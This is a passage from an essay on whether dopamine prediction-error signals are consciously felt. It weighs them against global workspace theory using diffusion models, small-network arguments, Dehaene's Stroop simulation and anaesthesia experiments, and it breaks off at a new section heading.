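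Dopamine can also reach neighbouring areas at different times. *Acetylcholine waves and dopamine release in the striatum* describes an imaging study that found dopamine travelling in waves across the striatum. The waves moved outwards from the midline when animals were learning that their own actions earned a reward, and inwards when the reward came regardless of what they did. A wave's direction could therefore indicate whether the animal's behaviour earned the reward. But a single cell in the wave's path would receive only a rise in dopamine at a certain time, not the wave's direction.

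Lerner, Holloway and Seiler (2020), in *Dopamine, Updated*, add two ideas. A sensory prediction error occurs when an outcome differs in kind from the expected one, even if it is just as valuable. With distributional coding, different neurons compare the same reward with different predictions. If an optimistic neuron predicts 8 and a pessimistic one predicts 2, a reward of 5 gives errors of −3 and +3. Together, such neurons can represent the range of likely rewards as well as the average. But if each error were felt by itself, the student's good result would produce both disappointment and pleasant surprise. Anyone who thinks people feel dopamine errors would have to explain how these errors combine into one feeling.

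*Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* shows how diffusion could deliver several errors at once. In its model, each dopamine neuron has ten release sites scattered through a cube of striatum. The concentration from each site falls to about 37 per cent over a tenth of the cube's width, so a receiving cell gets a weighted mixture of all the neurons' signals, with the nearest sites counting most. If two neurons carry errors of +6 and −2, a cell that weights them 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 = +5.2. A cell with the weights reversed receives 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.2, so the two cells would learn in opposite directions from the same event.

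This variety makes it harder to treat dopamine as a single message to the whole brain. A nearly uniform signal would give every target much the same information, but very little of it. Regional variation adds information overall, but it also means that different targets receive different parts of it. In workspace theory, many systems receive the same content, so evidence for richer dopamine signals is not automatically evidence that dopamine works more like a workspace broadcast.

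### What reaches a target cell

Even if the midbrain sent the same error everywhere, dopamine would not rise by the same amount everywhere. In one of Spühler and Hauri's simulations, half of the release sites in the cube responded to a 15-hertz burst lasting 150 milliseconds. Dopamine rose by 14 per cent on average, but it more than doubled right beside an active site and rose by less than 1 per cent in about a twentieth of the volume. Spühler and Hauri suggest that cells respond to changes from their local baseline, because the absolute level mostly reflects how close a cell is to a release site. But the size of the change also depends on location, so a cell can't recover the size of the error from the change alone.

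In the simulation, dopamine rose by an average of 31 per cent when half of the sites fired at 26 hertz for 150 milliseconds, but dropped by only 8.5 per cent when half fell silent for the same time. A pause in midbrain firing after a bad outcome may therefore be a much weaker signal in sparsely supplied cortex than recordings of dopamine neurons suggest.

Not every rise in dopamine comes from an error signal in the midbrain. Özçete and colleagues describe how cells in the striatum that release acetylcholine can trigger firing in the far ends of dopamine axons, and dopamine release follows about 10 milliseconds later. They say it is still uncertain how much this contributes in living animals. If it contributes a lot, recordings from dopamine cell bodies will miss part of what the targets receive.

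Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, points out that dopamine affects both learning and motivation, so a target cell needs some way to distinguish a signal to learn from a signal to move. Dopamine can promote movement within a fraction of a second, which conflicts with the traditional view that fast changes are for learning and slow ones for motivation. Berke suggests that the target neurons switch between a learning mode and a performance mode, perhaps under the control of those same acetylcholine cells. What a rise in dopamine means would then depend on the state of the cell that received it.

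The immediate effects can nevertheless spread through a whole network. Colangelo and colleagues simulated a patch of rat sensory cortex with more than 160,000 neurons in a sleep-like state with slow, synchronised waves, then activated its dopamine or serotonin fibres for two seconds. Both chemicals weakened the slow waves and made the neurons fire less in step, even though the fibres were sparse. This changes how the patch processes any input. The model assumed how each chemical affects each type of cell, so it is better evidence of what such effects would do to a network than of whether they occur.

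The learning effects last longer, but the signal behind them is just as unspecific. The student's error would also have been +6 if she had expected 1 and received 7, and it could have come from a meal or a compliment instead of a grade. A cell that could distinguish eight levels of dopamine would get at most three bits of information from each reading (2³ = 8), and none would identify what had gone well.

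Beeler and Dreyer propose a reason why the dopamine system has such varied input and such simple output. Dopamine neurons receive input from all over the brain, including many regions with partial information about value, and they fire together when enough of that input converges. On this hypothesis, the burst signals that many parts of the brain have detected something important, and its function is to coordinate them rather than inform them about the details. Beeler and Dreyer don't present this explanation as established.

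The details reach the striatum separately, through ordinary synapses from neurons in the cortex, and the pattern of active synapses differs between an 85 and a 58. Dopamine changes how the receiving cells respond to that pattern and influences which of those synapses will be stronger next time.

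## Is reaching the whole brain enough?

Dopamine already looks unlike a workspace broadcast, but long axons can't be the difference, because the workspace relies on them too (Dehaene and Changeux, 2011). The six requirements for conscious access allow a closer comparison.

The answers depend partly on how varied the dopamine signal is. In the uniform version below, every target gets the same error, such as the student's +6. In the varied version, targets get errors that differ in size, time scale or subject.

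| Requirement | One uniform error | Errors that vary by region |
|---|---|---|
| Specific content | Barely. A target gets "better" or "worse" and a rough size, but not what went well. | A little more. A target may also get a time scale, or a sign that the reward was of an unexpected kind. |
| Selection | No. The error goes out all the time and doesn't displace a rival content. | No. Several errors go out side by side. |
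| Many consumer systems | Partly. Many regions receive it, but it is unclear whether memory, planning and speech each take it up. | Less. Regions receive different signals, so fewer systems share one content. |
| Flexible use | Unproven. Receptors and recent activity could explain why cells respond differently. | Unproven, for the same reason. |
| Persistence | Probably. A burst lasts up to about 200 milliseconds, and the minimum is about 100 to 200. | Probably, although the timing differs between regions. |
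| Two-way exchange | Partly. Dopamine neurons get input from much of the brain, but it is unclear whether this feedback holds any particular content in place. | Partly. Separate loops might serve separate regions. |

The variety may add little content. In an experiment that Kishida and Sands describe, rats learned that certain smells predicted chocolate or vanilla milk in different amounts. The rats liked both flavours equally. Their dopamine neurons tracked whether the amount was better or worse than expected, but they also fired an extra burst when either flavour unexpectedly replaced the other, even if the amount was right. Unless different neurons respond to the two swaps, a cell that received only this burst would get information that something had changed, but not about which flavour the rat was now drinking.

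Differences between dopamine signals also limit how much of the brain each one reaches. In a mouse study that Kishida and Sands review, dopamine axons in the rear tail of the striatum responded strongly to new cues of any kind. Axons in the lower striatum responded to a new cue only after it had come to predict a reward. The first region received roughly a novelty signal and the second roughly a reward-value signal, so neither signal reached both regions.

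A global workspace makes its whole pattern of activity available to each consumer system, whereas a patch of striatum receives only the dopamine released near it. A defender could answer that the content is the whole pattern of dopamine across the brain, since workspace contents are also patterns across many neurons. Even then, no patch would receive that content. If some other system detected the whole pattern and passed it on, that system would be doing the broadcasting.

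Dopamine does worst on selection. Kishida and Sands point out that on the standard theory, even an unchanged firing rate signals that things are as expected. The dopamine signal therefore never gives way to another, whereas "85 in chemistry" does when the student's phone rings. The closest thing to selection is dopamine neurons' response to sudden sights and sounds. In older animal recordings, they fired in bursts after such events when the animal was resting, but not when it was asleep or busy with something more valuable. This looks like competition for attention, but the competition may be over before the sensory signal reaches the dopamine neurons, in which case their burst only reflects the result.

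So dopamine release does not meet the requirements of either version of the workspace theory. Someone could still drop those requirements and claim that wide reach alone is enough to make a signal felt.

### Other things that reach the whole brain

If reaching the whole brain is enough to make pleasure and displeasure felt, dopamine is not the best candidate. Blood vessels run throughout the brain, and substances in the blood can reach areas where dopamine axons are sparse.

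Glucose is the brain's main fuel. A student's blood glucose rises after lunch and falls again during the afternoon, usually without her noticing. If it drops very low, she may feel shaky, sweaty and confused. But she feels these symptoms rather than the low glucose itself, and she could easily mistake them for nerves about an exam.

Thyroid hormone enters the brain from the blood and changes which genes neurons use. A person with too little of it may feel tired and low for months without suspecting that a hormone is the cause. The shortage changes her experience, but she doesn't feel the low hormone level itself.

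Temperature has the widest reach, since it affects how fast every neuron works. But people feel hot and cold through specialised nerve cells that respond to temperature and pass signals on. The warmth of a neuron in the visual cortex doesn't make anyone feel warm.

Anaesthetics are the most difficult case for the claim that reaching the whole brain is enough to make a signal felt. Propofol, for example, spreads through the brain within a minute or so and changes the activity of neurons almost everywhere. If reach were enough, the patient should feel the drug more and more as it spread, but she stops feeling anything. This may not be a fair test of what happens in an awake brain, because the drug may remove something that every feeling needs. If so, reach makes things felt only when other conditions are in place, and those conditions might be what makes the difference.

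Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, offer two closer parallels from the rest of the body. They argue that the immune system and the vegetative nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat and digestion, also broadcast signals to many receivers. Workspace theorists don't regard either system as conscious.

A theorist can take conscious broadcasts literally and still doubt that distance matters. In *Scaling up from sentience*, a paper on how consciousness might have evolved, Lacalli (2025) considers broadcasts through electric fields or through chemicals released outside synapses. He separates how far a signal travels from how strong it is at its source, and suggests that the strength could be what matters. On that view, a small group of cells could produce a feeling with a signal that stayed local. Lacalli also allows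 that some broadcasting centres may have no conscious component, and he expects them to be hard to tell apart from conscious ones in experiments.

### A signal that carries information

The defender's best reply is that the dopamine error signal carries information about value, whereas glucose is fuel, temperature is a physical condition, and an anaesthetic comes from outside the body. The signal's targets also respond in a way that suits the information, for example by strengthening the synapses that led to a good result. The premise should then be that the brain feels whatever it broadcasts *as information about value* to cells that can respond to it.

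This premise is better and avoids the problems with temperature and anaesthetics, but it has more trouble with hormones. The adrenal glands release cortisol when the body faces a demand, and many parts of the brain have receptors for it. Cortisol affects memory and alertness, among other things, so its targets respond to information about something that matters to the person. Yet cortisol also rises around waking on ordinary mornings, and most people don't feel this as a threat.

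The defender can point out that cortisol is slow and doesn't carry a signed error, but a thermostat does carry one. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) describes a thermostat as a network of two neurons, in which a temperature sensor is connected to a cell that switches a heater. If the room is too cold, the thermostat detects the shortfall and corrects it. Suppose an engineer connects the same sensor to every heater in a large building. The signal reaches much further, and every heater still responds correctly, but it is hard to believe that this makes the building feel uncomfortable.

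Learning from the signal doesn't obviously make it felt either. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) cites experiments in which rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, and worms with 302 neurons each, learned to avoid something harmful. He thinks it would be credulous to infer from this kind of learning alone that the cords or the worms are conscious, though he doesn't rule it out.

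Kishida and Sands similarly write that software that learns from reward prediction errors "obviously" has no subjective experience of reward. In some of these programs, one error adjusts a great many stored values at once, so if Kishida and Sands are right, an error can reach a large part of a learner without being felt. But they don't argue for the claim, and someone who already thinks that reach and information are enough to make an error felt could reject it.

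The improved premise also leaves little role for reach. If information about value makes an error felt, people should also feel the errors that narrower pathways carry to select groups of cells. The defender can reply that a feeling needs reach as well. Workspace theorists have a reason to say this about their own kind of broadcast, because reach lets many systems use the same content for different purposes. The defender can't give the same reason until someone shows that dopamine's targets use the error in this way.

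### A workspace made of a few neurons

The thermostat is also a problem for workspace theory. Herzog and colleagues introduced it as part of a general objection they call the small network argument. They claim that for each model of consciousness they consider, one can design a very small network that meets the model's criteria but that nobody would want to call conscious. If consciousness requires only signals that travel in loops, two neurons that excite each other are enough. If it requires a competition with one winner, seven neurons are enough: three competitors, three inputs and one that controls how closely an input has to match.

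Doerig and colleagues apply the argument directly to the global workspace. In their example, two outer neurons are connected to a small workspace whose neurons signal back and forth. Suppose one outer neuron responds to light and the other to sound, and each is linked to its own workspace neuron. The two workspace neurons inhibit each other. When the light is stronger than the sound, the light's workspace neuron silences the other one, stays active through a loop with the outer light neuron, and sends its signal to both outer neurons. These four cells have content, competition, some persistence and two-way signalling.

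They have few consumer systems and do very little with what they receive, so a workspace theorist can fairly say that they fail two of the six requirements. But adding consumers is easy. In one of He and Wu's small artificial networks, three modules each combined the same broadcast with their own stored information. A theorist who wants to exclude networks like that has to say how many modules would be enough, and why.

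Herzog and colleagues try several repairs of this kind. They argue that requiring more neurons doesn't work, because we have no more reason to call a line of ten billion neurons conscious than a line of three, if each neuron is connected only to its neighbours. They argue that requiring attention doesn't help either, because a few extra cells can supply an input that favours one signal over another.

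A minimum level of complexity looks more promising. One well-known measure gives a high score to tightly connected clusters that can take on many different states. Herzog and colleagues answer it with nine neurons in three clusters of three. Let p bits describe the state of each neuron, so that it has 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a cluster settle the first bit by majority in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on. The total time is

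100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds

which is always less than 200. With p = 10, each neuron has 1,024 possible states and the cluster agrees on one of them in 199.8 milliseconds. Real neurons couldn't do this, because the tenth vote would take only 0.2 milliseconds, less time than a neuron needs to fire once. Still, the example shows that a high score on the measure doesn't require a large network.

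A theorist could instead accept that the tiny workspace is slightly conscious. Doerig and colleagues reply that the human brain would then contain billions of conscious workspaces, since so many of its parts have the same basic structure. The theory would need a rule to identify which one corresponds to the student's experience of her grade.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, thinks theorists have to choose between these options. She considers it unscientific to add a minimum size or a requirement for living tissue just to avoid an uncomfortable result, if the addition explains nothing else. She also notes that Dehaene and his colleagues said in 1998 that their own simple model was not a full description of a conscious workspace, which leaves open what a full description would add. Albantakis favours integrated information theory, whose supporters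 already accept that very simple systems can be conscious, so the second option is less of a problem for her than for most workspace theorists.

The objection relies on the intuition that a handful of neurons feels nothing, which can't be tested because the neurons can't report what they feel. The thermostat argument against dopamine relies on the same kind of intuition, so it would be unfair to apply that intuition to one broadcast and not the other. The workspace does have an advantage in the human evidence, since brain activity spreads further when people see a faint stimulus than when they miss it. This is a reason to think that the workspace makes the difference between conscious and unconscious processing in a human brain, where everything else that consciousness needs is already present, but a much weaker reason to think that a workspace would produce consciousness anywhere else.

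### Two readings of the theory

Birch distinguishes a cautious and an ambitious reading of workspace theory, depending on how far the theory is taken to extend beyond this evidence. On the cautious reading, the theory covers only healthy adult humans who can report their experiences. On the ambitious reading, entering a global workspace makes any state conscious, so finding a workspace in an animal would be evidence that the animal is conscious.

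The cautious reading doesn't apply to small networks, so they don't count against it. They are a problem for the ambitious reading, and Birch raises a related one. Suppose a person loses the ability to speak, and then the ability to work out what other people are thinking. She has lost two consumer systems. How many more could she lose before what remained was no longer a global workspace of the right kind? If any broadcast network is enough, very simple robots are conscious, but there is also no reason to require every consumer system that humans have. Birch argues that to find out which systems are dispensable, researchers would first have to know which animals and which patients with brain damage are conscious, and that is what they hoped to learn from the theory. Limiting the ambitious reading to living organisms excludes the robots but doesn't solve this problem.

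The two readings also affect what we can conclude when a state isn't in a workspace. The student has a workspace, but her dopamine error may not have entered it. Birch supposes for the sake of argument that in people like her, all and only the states that enter the workspace are conscious. On that assumption, even the cautious reading implies that she doesn't feel an error that stays outside. This conclusion depends on the word "only", which Lamme and others who think experience can occur without access would reject.

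A mouse is a different case, and it matters because so much of the evidence about dopamine comes from animals. If neuroscientists established that mice have nothing that counts as a global workspace, the cautious reading still wouldn't tell us whether a mouse feels its dopamine errors. The ambitious reading wouldn't settle the question either, because it only makes a workspace *sufficient* for consciousness. A mouse might be conscious in some other way, just as a street can be wet when it hasn't rained. The discovery would remove one reason to think that mice have feelings, without showing that they don't.

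To draw that stronger conclusion, we would need to know that nothing without a workspace can be conscious. Birch thinks minimum requirements like this are even harder to establish than sufficient conditions, and he finds no agreement on what they are. So if the theory is right about healthy adults, dopamine's failures in the table count against felt errors in them. In mice, those failures show only that dopamine doesn't supply a workspace.

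In animals, Birch would rather look for a group of abilities that depend on awareness in people. One candidate is learning to time a blink when a tone is followed a second later by a puff of air to the eye. In the experiments he cites, people learned this only if they were aware of the link between the tone and the puff. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people could learn to blink without this awareness, although researchers dispute that finding. If it holds, the fact that a mouse learns from an error is little evidence of whether it is conscious, and the kinds of learning it can do would matter much more.

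## What do neuromodulators do in workspace models, and do experiments agree?

Workspace theorists gave the brain's arousal systems a role in their models from the start. In his 1988 book, Baars proposed that the broadcast comes from the brainstem and the thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex. Many of the cells that release neuromodulators lie in the same part of the brainstem. If he was right, the chemical broadcast and the workspace broadcast might rely on many of the same brain structures, and dopamine's error signal would be more closely tied to consciousness than we would expect from how poorly it meets the six requirements.

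### From the brainstem to the cortex

Baars looked for a structure that could carry such a broadcast and was closely connected with being awake. His main candidate was the reticular formation, a net of neurons in the brainstem that gets signals from all the senses and from the systems for movement. He combined it with parts of the thalamus, including fibres that rise to all parts of the cortex, and called the result the extended reticular-thalamic activating system.

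In Baars's example, a glass falls on someone's right while a voice speaks into her left ear. Areas of the cortex analyse both events, and the resulting messages compete for access to the thalamus and perhaps the reticular formation. If she was half expecting the glass to fall, the systems that move her hand support that message and it gains access. The thalamus then sends it out across the cortex. An area of the cortex supplies the content, "falling glass", and the activating system distributes it. Baars compares the brainstem part of this system to a dimmer switch that makes a searchlight brighter or weaker but doesn't aim it.

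That comparison gives the brainstem a modest role, because turning up a lamp lets someone see more of a room without adding anything to it.

The theory then moved further from the brainstem. According to Newman and Baars (1993), theories of consciousness centred below the cortex had fallen out of favour by the 1970s, partly because pathways that looked diffuse when researchers stimulated them turned out to have fairly orderly connections. Newman and Baars insist that "global" in their model refers to a level of processing at which a single coherent flow of information emerges, and doesn't mean diffuse. They also write that people are aware only of the stream of images that the attention systems bind together, not of the activity of those systems.

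In *Neuronal mechanisms of consciousness*, Baars, Newman and Taylor (1998) distinguished more sharply between the state of consciousness and its contents. In their view, the brainstem and its connections through the thalamus support the state, while the cortex produces the detailed contents. They now considered the sensory areas of the cortex a more plausible workspace, at least for sensory experience. The same year, Dehaene's group published a model whose workspace consisted of cortical neurons with long axons.

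One remark in the paper by Baars and colleagues suggests otherwise. John Taylor, the mathematician among them, had suggested that consciousness has an emotional component. They doubt that this component has a specific site in the cortex and suggest that the brain distributes it more diffusely, especially through dopamine and related chemicals. This is close to saying that people feel the chemical broadcast. But the remark is a single sentence and offers no mechanism or evidence, and the models that theorists later simulated use these chemicals quite differently.

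### Learning to ignore a word

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, simulated a person doing the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If the word "red" appears in green ink, the correct answer is "green". This is hard because people are so practised at reading.

The network has four units for words, four for ink colours and four for spoken answers. A direct connection links each word and each colour to its name, and the connections from the words are stronger. These units alone are enough for the network to read a word or name a patch of colour. The workspace units sit above them, with long-range connections to one another and patchy, partly random connections to everything else. A pattern of activity in the workspace can amplify some of the lower units and suppress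 others.

After each answer, the network receives a reward signal, R, which is +1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. R is diffuse, so every modifiable connection gets the same value. Each one then changes by

Δw = ε · R · S(pre) · (2S(post) − 1)

ε is the learning rate, and S(pre) and S(post) are the activities of the sending and receiving units, between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sending unit is fully active. After a right answer, the connection strengthens by 0.1 × 1 × 1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1 if the receiving unit was also fully active, and weakens by 0.1 if it was silent. After a wrong answer, these changes have the opposite signs.

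This is a three-factor rule, but R isn't a reward prediction error. The network gets the same +1 for its hundredth right answer in a row as for its first, whereas a dopamine prediction error would have shrunk to almost nothing by then. So the model shows what a diffuse success signal can do in a workspace, but applying it to dopamine requires assuming that a prediction error would work similarly.

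R has a second, faster effect. Active units in the workspace sustain a pattern by exciting one another. After a wrong answer, each link between two units that were both more than half active temporarily loses half its current strength. A link at full strength falls from 1 to 0.5, then regains a fifth of the remaining gap after each right answer, rising to 0.6 and then 0.68. The error therefore makes the current pattern unstable, and a different one can take over. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that receptors could do this in a real brain by briefly becoming more or less sensitive where a diffuse reward chemical coincides with a local trace of recent activity.

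A separate vigilance signal, V, affects all the workspace units. An error raises V by half the distance to 1, and a correct answer lowers it by a tenth of its current value. If V starts at 0.2, an error raises it to 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6, and a correct answer then lowers it to 0.54. It takes 11 correct answers in a row to bring V back below 0.2, so one error keeps vigilance raised for some time.

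Vigilance multiplies the input that each workspace unit receives from elsewhere. Suppose two units have inputs of +1.5 and −1.5. The model's formula for activity, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), gives them activities of 0.82 and 0.18. If vigilance multiplies both inputs by 1.5, the activities become 0.90 and 0.10. Vigilance therefore increases the lead of whichever unit already has the stronger input.

In one simulation of 200 trials, the Stroop task starts without warning after trial 20. At first the network keeps reading the words and makes a string of errors. Vigilance rises sharply, and the workspace starts producing one pattern after another. This search lasts about 30 trials, though it took from 5 to 50 in runs with different starting connections. It ends when the workspace produces, by chance, a pattern that amplifies the colour units and suppresses the word units. Correct answers then stabilise it.

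For a while after this, the network needs the workspace on every trial, and any lapse in its activity produces an error that immediately reactivates it. But R has also been changing the direct connections between the lower units, gradually strengthening the path from colour to name. Eventually the network can do the task without the workspace, which then becomes inactive.

The reward signal, R, determines which patterns survive in the workspace, but none of those patterns represents R. The winning pattern amounts to "attend to the colour". R also keeps arriving after workspace activity has stopped, so in this model the error signal can occur without any workspace broadcast.

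The current pattern can collapse without displeasure, which is a problem for a defender of felt errors who could answer that displeasure just is that collapse. When the student sees a 58, her thoughts may jump from retaking the course to complaining to the professor to changing her degree. But when people play a guessing game for fun, each wrong guess also knocks out their last idea, and it doesn't make them miserable. The collapse might be part of what makes a bad surprise unpleasant, but something else would have to explain why the grade feels bad and the game doesn't. Dehaene and colleagues offer the model as an account of mental effort and don't claim to have explained this difference.

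### The same chemicals in two places

Workspace theory gives neuromodulators a more complicated role than its simulations do, because simulations need simple signals. In *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, Changeux and Dehaene (2008) describe evaluation circuits that exchange signals with the workspace and attach a positive or negative value to its current contents. These circuits include the amygdala, the ventral striatum, parts of the frontal cortex, and the pathways that carry dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine to the cortex.

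Evaluation circuits can evaluate thoughts as well as events. If the student imagines telling her parents about a 58, these circuits predict a bad outcome and send signals back to the workspace that make the thought less stable, so she may soon think about something else. Changeux and Dehaene call this autoevaluation.

All four chemicals appear again in the system that controls how active the workspace is overall, along with histamine and orexin, a chemical from the hypothalamus that promotes wakefulness. So dopamine has one role in judging particular contents and another in setting the level of activity for all of them.

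Neither role makes dopamine a conscious content. Evaluation circuits are specialised systems outside the workspace, and on this theory their information is unconscious until the workspace takes it up. They could supply a conscious content such as "this is bad", but some further step has to bring it into the workspace. The arousal role is even less promising. Changeux and Dehaene say that arousal signals increase when something is novel, unpredicted or emotionally relevant. Good and bad surprises both fit that description, so a rise in arousal couldn't by itself make an 85 pleasant and a 58 unpleasant.

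### An arousal threshold

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, had already simulated the arousal role in much more detail. Their network is made of columns of 120 neurons that link the thalamus and the cortex. The columns form a four-level hierarchy, from an early sensory area to higher areas, with one column at each level for each of two rival stimuli.

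Dehaene and Changeux model the combined effect of the arousal chemicals as a single electric current that pushes all the neurons closer to firing. Among these chemicals, they mention acetylcholine, noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine, but not dopamine.

With this current at 1.0 microamps per square centimetre, a stimulus lasting only 5 milliseconds could ignite the whole hierarchy. At 0.8, the stimulus had to last 15 milliseconds, and at 0.6, more than 30. With even less current, a long and intense stimulus got no further than the thalamus and the first stages of the cortex. A sleepy student might therefore miss a notification that she would notice when fully awake.

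Near the threshold, chance also affects whether a stimulus ignites the network. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times with the arousal current fixed at 0.9. The network either ignited fully or didn't ignite at all, with little in between. The outcome depended partly on whether the stimulus arrived at a favourable moment in the network's own rhythm. So the arousal current affects how likely a stimulus is to become conscious, but doesn't determine it alone.

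More arousal doesn't always help people notice things, either. When arousal in the model rises above about 1.2, the network begins to ignite by itself, in one pattern after another. If a stimulus arrives during one of these episodes, a rival pattern already occupies the workspace and the stimulus dies out. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one thing fail to see something else in plain view. A student whose mind is racing could miss the notification in the same way.

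This makes arousal an enabling condition that comes in degrees. It affects how easily contents enter the workspace, and too much of it favours internal contents over external ones. But the stimulus or the network's own connections determine what the content is, and the same current helps an 85 and a 58 equally.

### Dopamine and holding things in mind

Dopamine has its own role in the model in *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* (Froudist-Walsh, Bliss and colleagues, 2021). People use working memory to keep a phone number in mind while they look for a pen. It depends on activity that continues after the stimulus has gone, which is somewhat like the self-sustaining activity of a workspace.

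Froudist-Walsh and colleagues measured the density of dopamine receptors per neuron across the cortex of macaque monkeys and found that it changes systematically along the hierarchy from sensory to higher areas. They then built this gradient into a simulation based on the actual connections between areas. The simulation reproduced the locations of persistent activity that researchers had found in more than 90 experiments. Working memory in the simulation followed an inverted U, performing best at intermediate dopamine levels and worse at lower or higher ones.

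*The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* describes a rise in one type of dopamine receptor, D1, towards the top of the hierarchy in primates. This fits Dehaene and colleagues' 1998 prediction that reward and arousal pathways would target workspace neurons in particular. But the paper also notes that many receptor measurements don't distinguish between cell types. A high density in prefrontal cortex could mean more receptors on the long-range neurons that matter to the theory, or on their neighbours.

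The inverted U also makes it harder to see how this effect could carry the sign of an error. A burst of dopamine improves working memory if dopamine starts out low but worsens it if dopamine starts out high, so the change in memory can't reliably signal to the rest of the brain that an outcome was better than expected.

### Drugs and perception

The 2005 model implies that drugs affecting arousal chemicals should change what people and animals notice. Dehaene and Changeux suggested testing this with nicotine, because it mimics acetylcholine at some receptors. Researchers have found that people with schizophrenia have an unusually high threshold for seeing briefly shown images, and Dehaene and Changeux predicted that nicotine might partly correct this.

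Noradrenaline's effects in experiments can be messy. In *Noradrenaline Improves Behavioral Contrast Sensitivity via the β-Adrenergic Receptor*, Mizuyama, Soma and colleagues (2016) trained rats to detect faint visual patterns and choose between two responses. When they gave the rats propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors, the rats needed more contrast to detect the patterns. Drugs that block two other types of receptor didn't have this effect. So noradrenaline seemed to lower the threshold for detection, as the model suggests.

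In *Noradrenaline modulates neuronal and perceptual visual detectability via β-adrenergic receptor*, researchers put propranolol directly onto the surface of rats' visual cortex, and this time the rats got better at detecting visual stimuli. Recordings from the same area showed that the drug reduced the neurons' background firing and increased their response to the stimulus, which may explain the improvement because the signal stood out more clearly. The two experiments used different tasks, and blocking receptors in one area may have different effects from blocking them more widely. Even so, one current that pushes every neuron in the same direction is too simple to explain both results. The rats' choices also show only that they detected something, which they might do without being conscious of it.

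In *Catecholamines alter the intrinsic variability of cortical population activity and perception*, volunteers watched a moving pattern that they could see as rotating in either of two directions. The direction they saw flipped back and forth even though the pattern itself did not change. They reported more flips after taking atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline and, in parts of the cortex, dopamine, than after taking a placebo or donepezil, which raises acetylcholine.

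The drug changed the course of an experience in volunteers who were already awake, so its effect goes beyond keeping people awake. This resembles how negative reward in the 1998 model makes another pattern replace the current one, although here there was no error for the drug to signal. But the drug changed how long people saw each direction without adding a new one, since both directions were already in the pattern they were viewing.

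### Waking animals from anaesthesia

The dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area are the ones most likely to carry reward errors, and activating them can wake anaesthetised animals. *Noninvasive Ultrasound Stimulation of Ventral Tegmental Area Induces Reanimation from General Anaesthesia* describes work in which Norman Taylor and colleagues did this in animals under 0.8 to 0.9 per cent isoflurane. The paper's own experiment got a similar result in mice by stimulating the region with ultrasound from outside the skull. A D1 receptor blocker greatly reduced the effect, but a D2 blocker did not prevent it.

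Ultrasound and electricity can affect other cells in the region, so a useful test is to kill only the dopamine neurons. *The Role of Dopaminergic VTA Neurons in General Anesthesia* reports an experiment that did this with a selective toxin. The animals took longer to recover from the anaesthetic propofol, but the loss had no other effect on anaesthesia. Since the animals still woke up, other arousal systems can apparently restore consciousness more slowly, unless enough dopamine neurons survived the toxin to explain the recovery.

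Researchers can also activate dopamine neurons selectively with light or designer drugs. *Dopaminergic Projections From the Ventral Tegmental Area to the Nucleus Accumbens* reports that mice took longer to lose consciousness under sevoflurane, and less time to regain it, when these neurons were activated. The neurons' own activity fell during anaesthesia and rose during recovery.

The effect has limits. In *Anesthetic State-Dependent Bidirectional Control of States of Consciousness*, researchers used light to activate only the dopamine neurons that receive input from a region called the medial septum. In lightly anaesthetised mice, the cortex became more active and muscle activity increased, but only one mouse in seven got to its feet and walked. The 95 per cent interval for the difference from control mice in the probability of getting up ran from −0.215 to 0.452, so stimulation may have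 made no difference to this. In deeply anaesthetised mice, the same stimulation had no evident effect on brain activity. A threshold model predicts roughly this pattern, since stimulation that is strong enough near the threshold may have no effect far below it.

These experiments manipulate the right neurons and establish cause and effect better than brain scans do, but they provide little evidence about whether error signals are felt. The dopamine neuron stimulation that wakes a mouse lasts much longer than the brief burst that follows an unexpected reward, and a person can wake up without feeling good.

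It is uncertain even whether waking an animal makes it conscious. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave 39 healthy men the anaesthetic propofol or dexmedetomidine until they stopped responding, then woke them and immediately asked what they had experienced. In a second experiment, they woke 37 men from sleep and asked the same question. Most of the volunteers had been having experiences while unresponsive, though typically without awareness of their surroundings. So a mouse that gets up when its dopamine neurons are stimulated may already have been conscious, in a state something like dreaming, and the neurons may have helped reconnect it with the world.

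### Patients who are awake but unaware

The reverse case occurs after some brain injuries, when patients in a vegetative state have periods of wakefulness but show no awareness of themselves or their surroundings. If they really are unaware, then enough arousal to open the eyes is not sufficient for experience. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes arousal as a prerequisite for consciousness, which would make it an enabling condition.

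The brain scans in *Dopaminergic brainstem disconnection is common to pharmacological and pathological consciousness perturbation* suggested that dopamine may be part of the explanation for some patients. *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness*, a review, describes a circuit through which a shortage of dopamine could make the cortex less active. Normally, neurons in the striatum inhibit the globus pallidus, which inhibits the central thalamus. The striatal neurons need ample dopamine and background activity to keep firing, and after a severe injury they may stop. The globus pallidus, no longer inhibited, then inhibits the thalamus, and the thalamus stops exciting the cortex.

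On this model, dopamine helps by reducing inhibition. Restoring a steady supply could therefore be enough for a patient to regain consciousness, whether or not her dopamine neurons also signal that things are better or worse than expected. According to the review, researchers don't yet fully understand how the drugs work, so the circuit is still a hypothesis.

### Arousal from moment to moment

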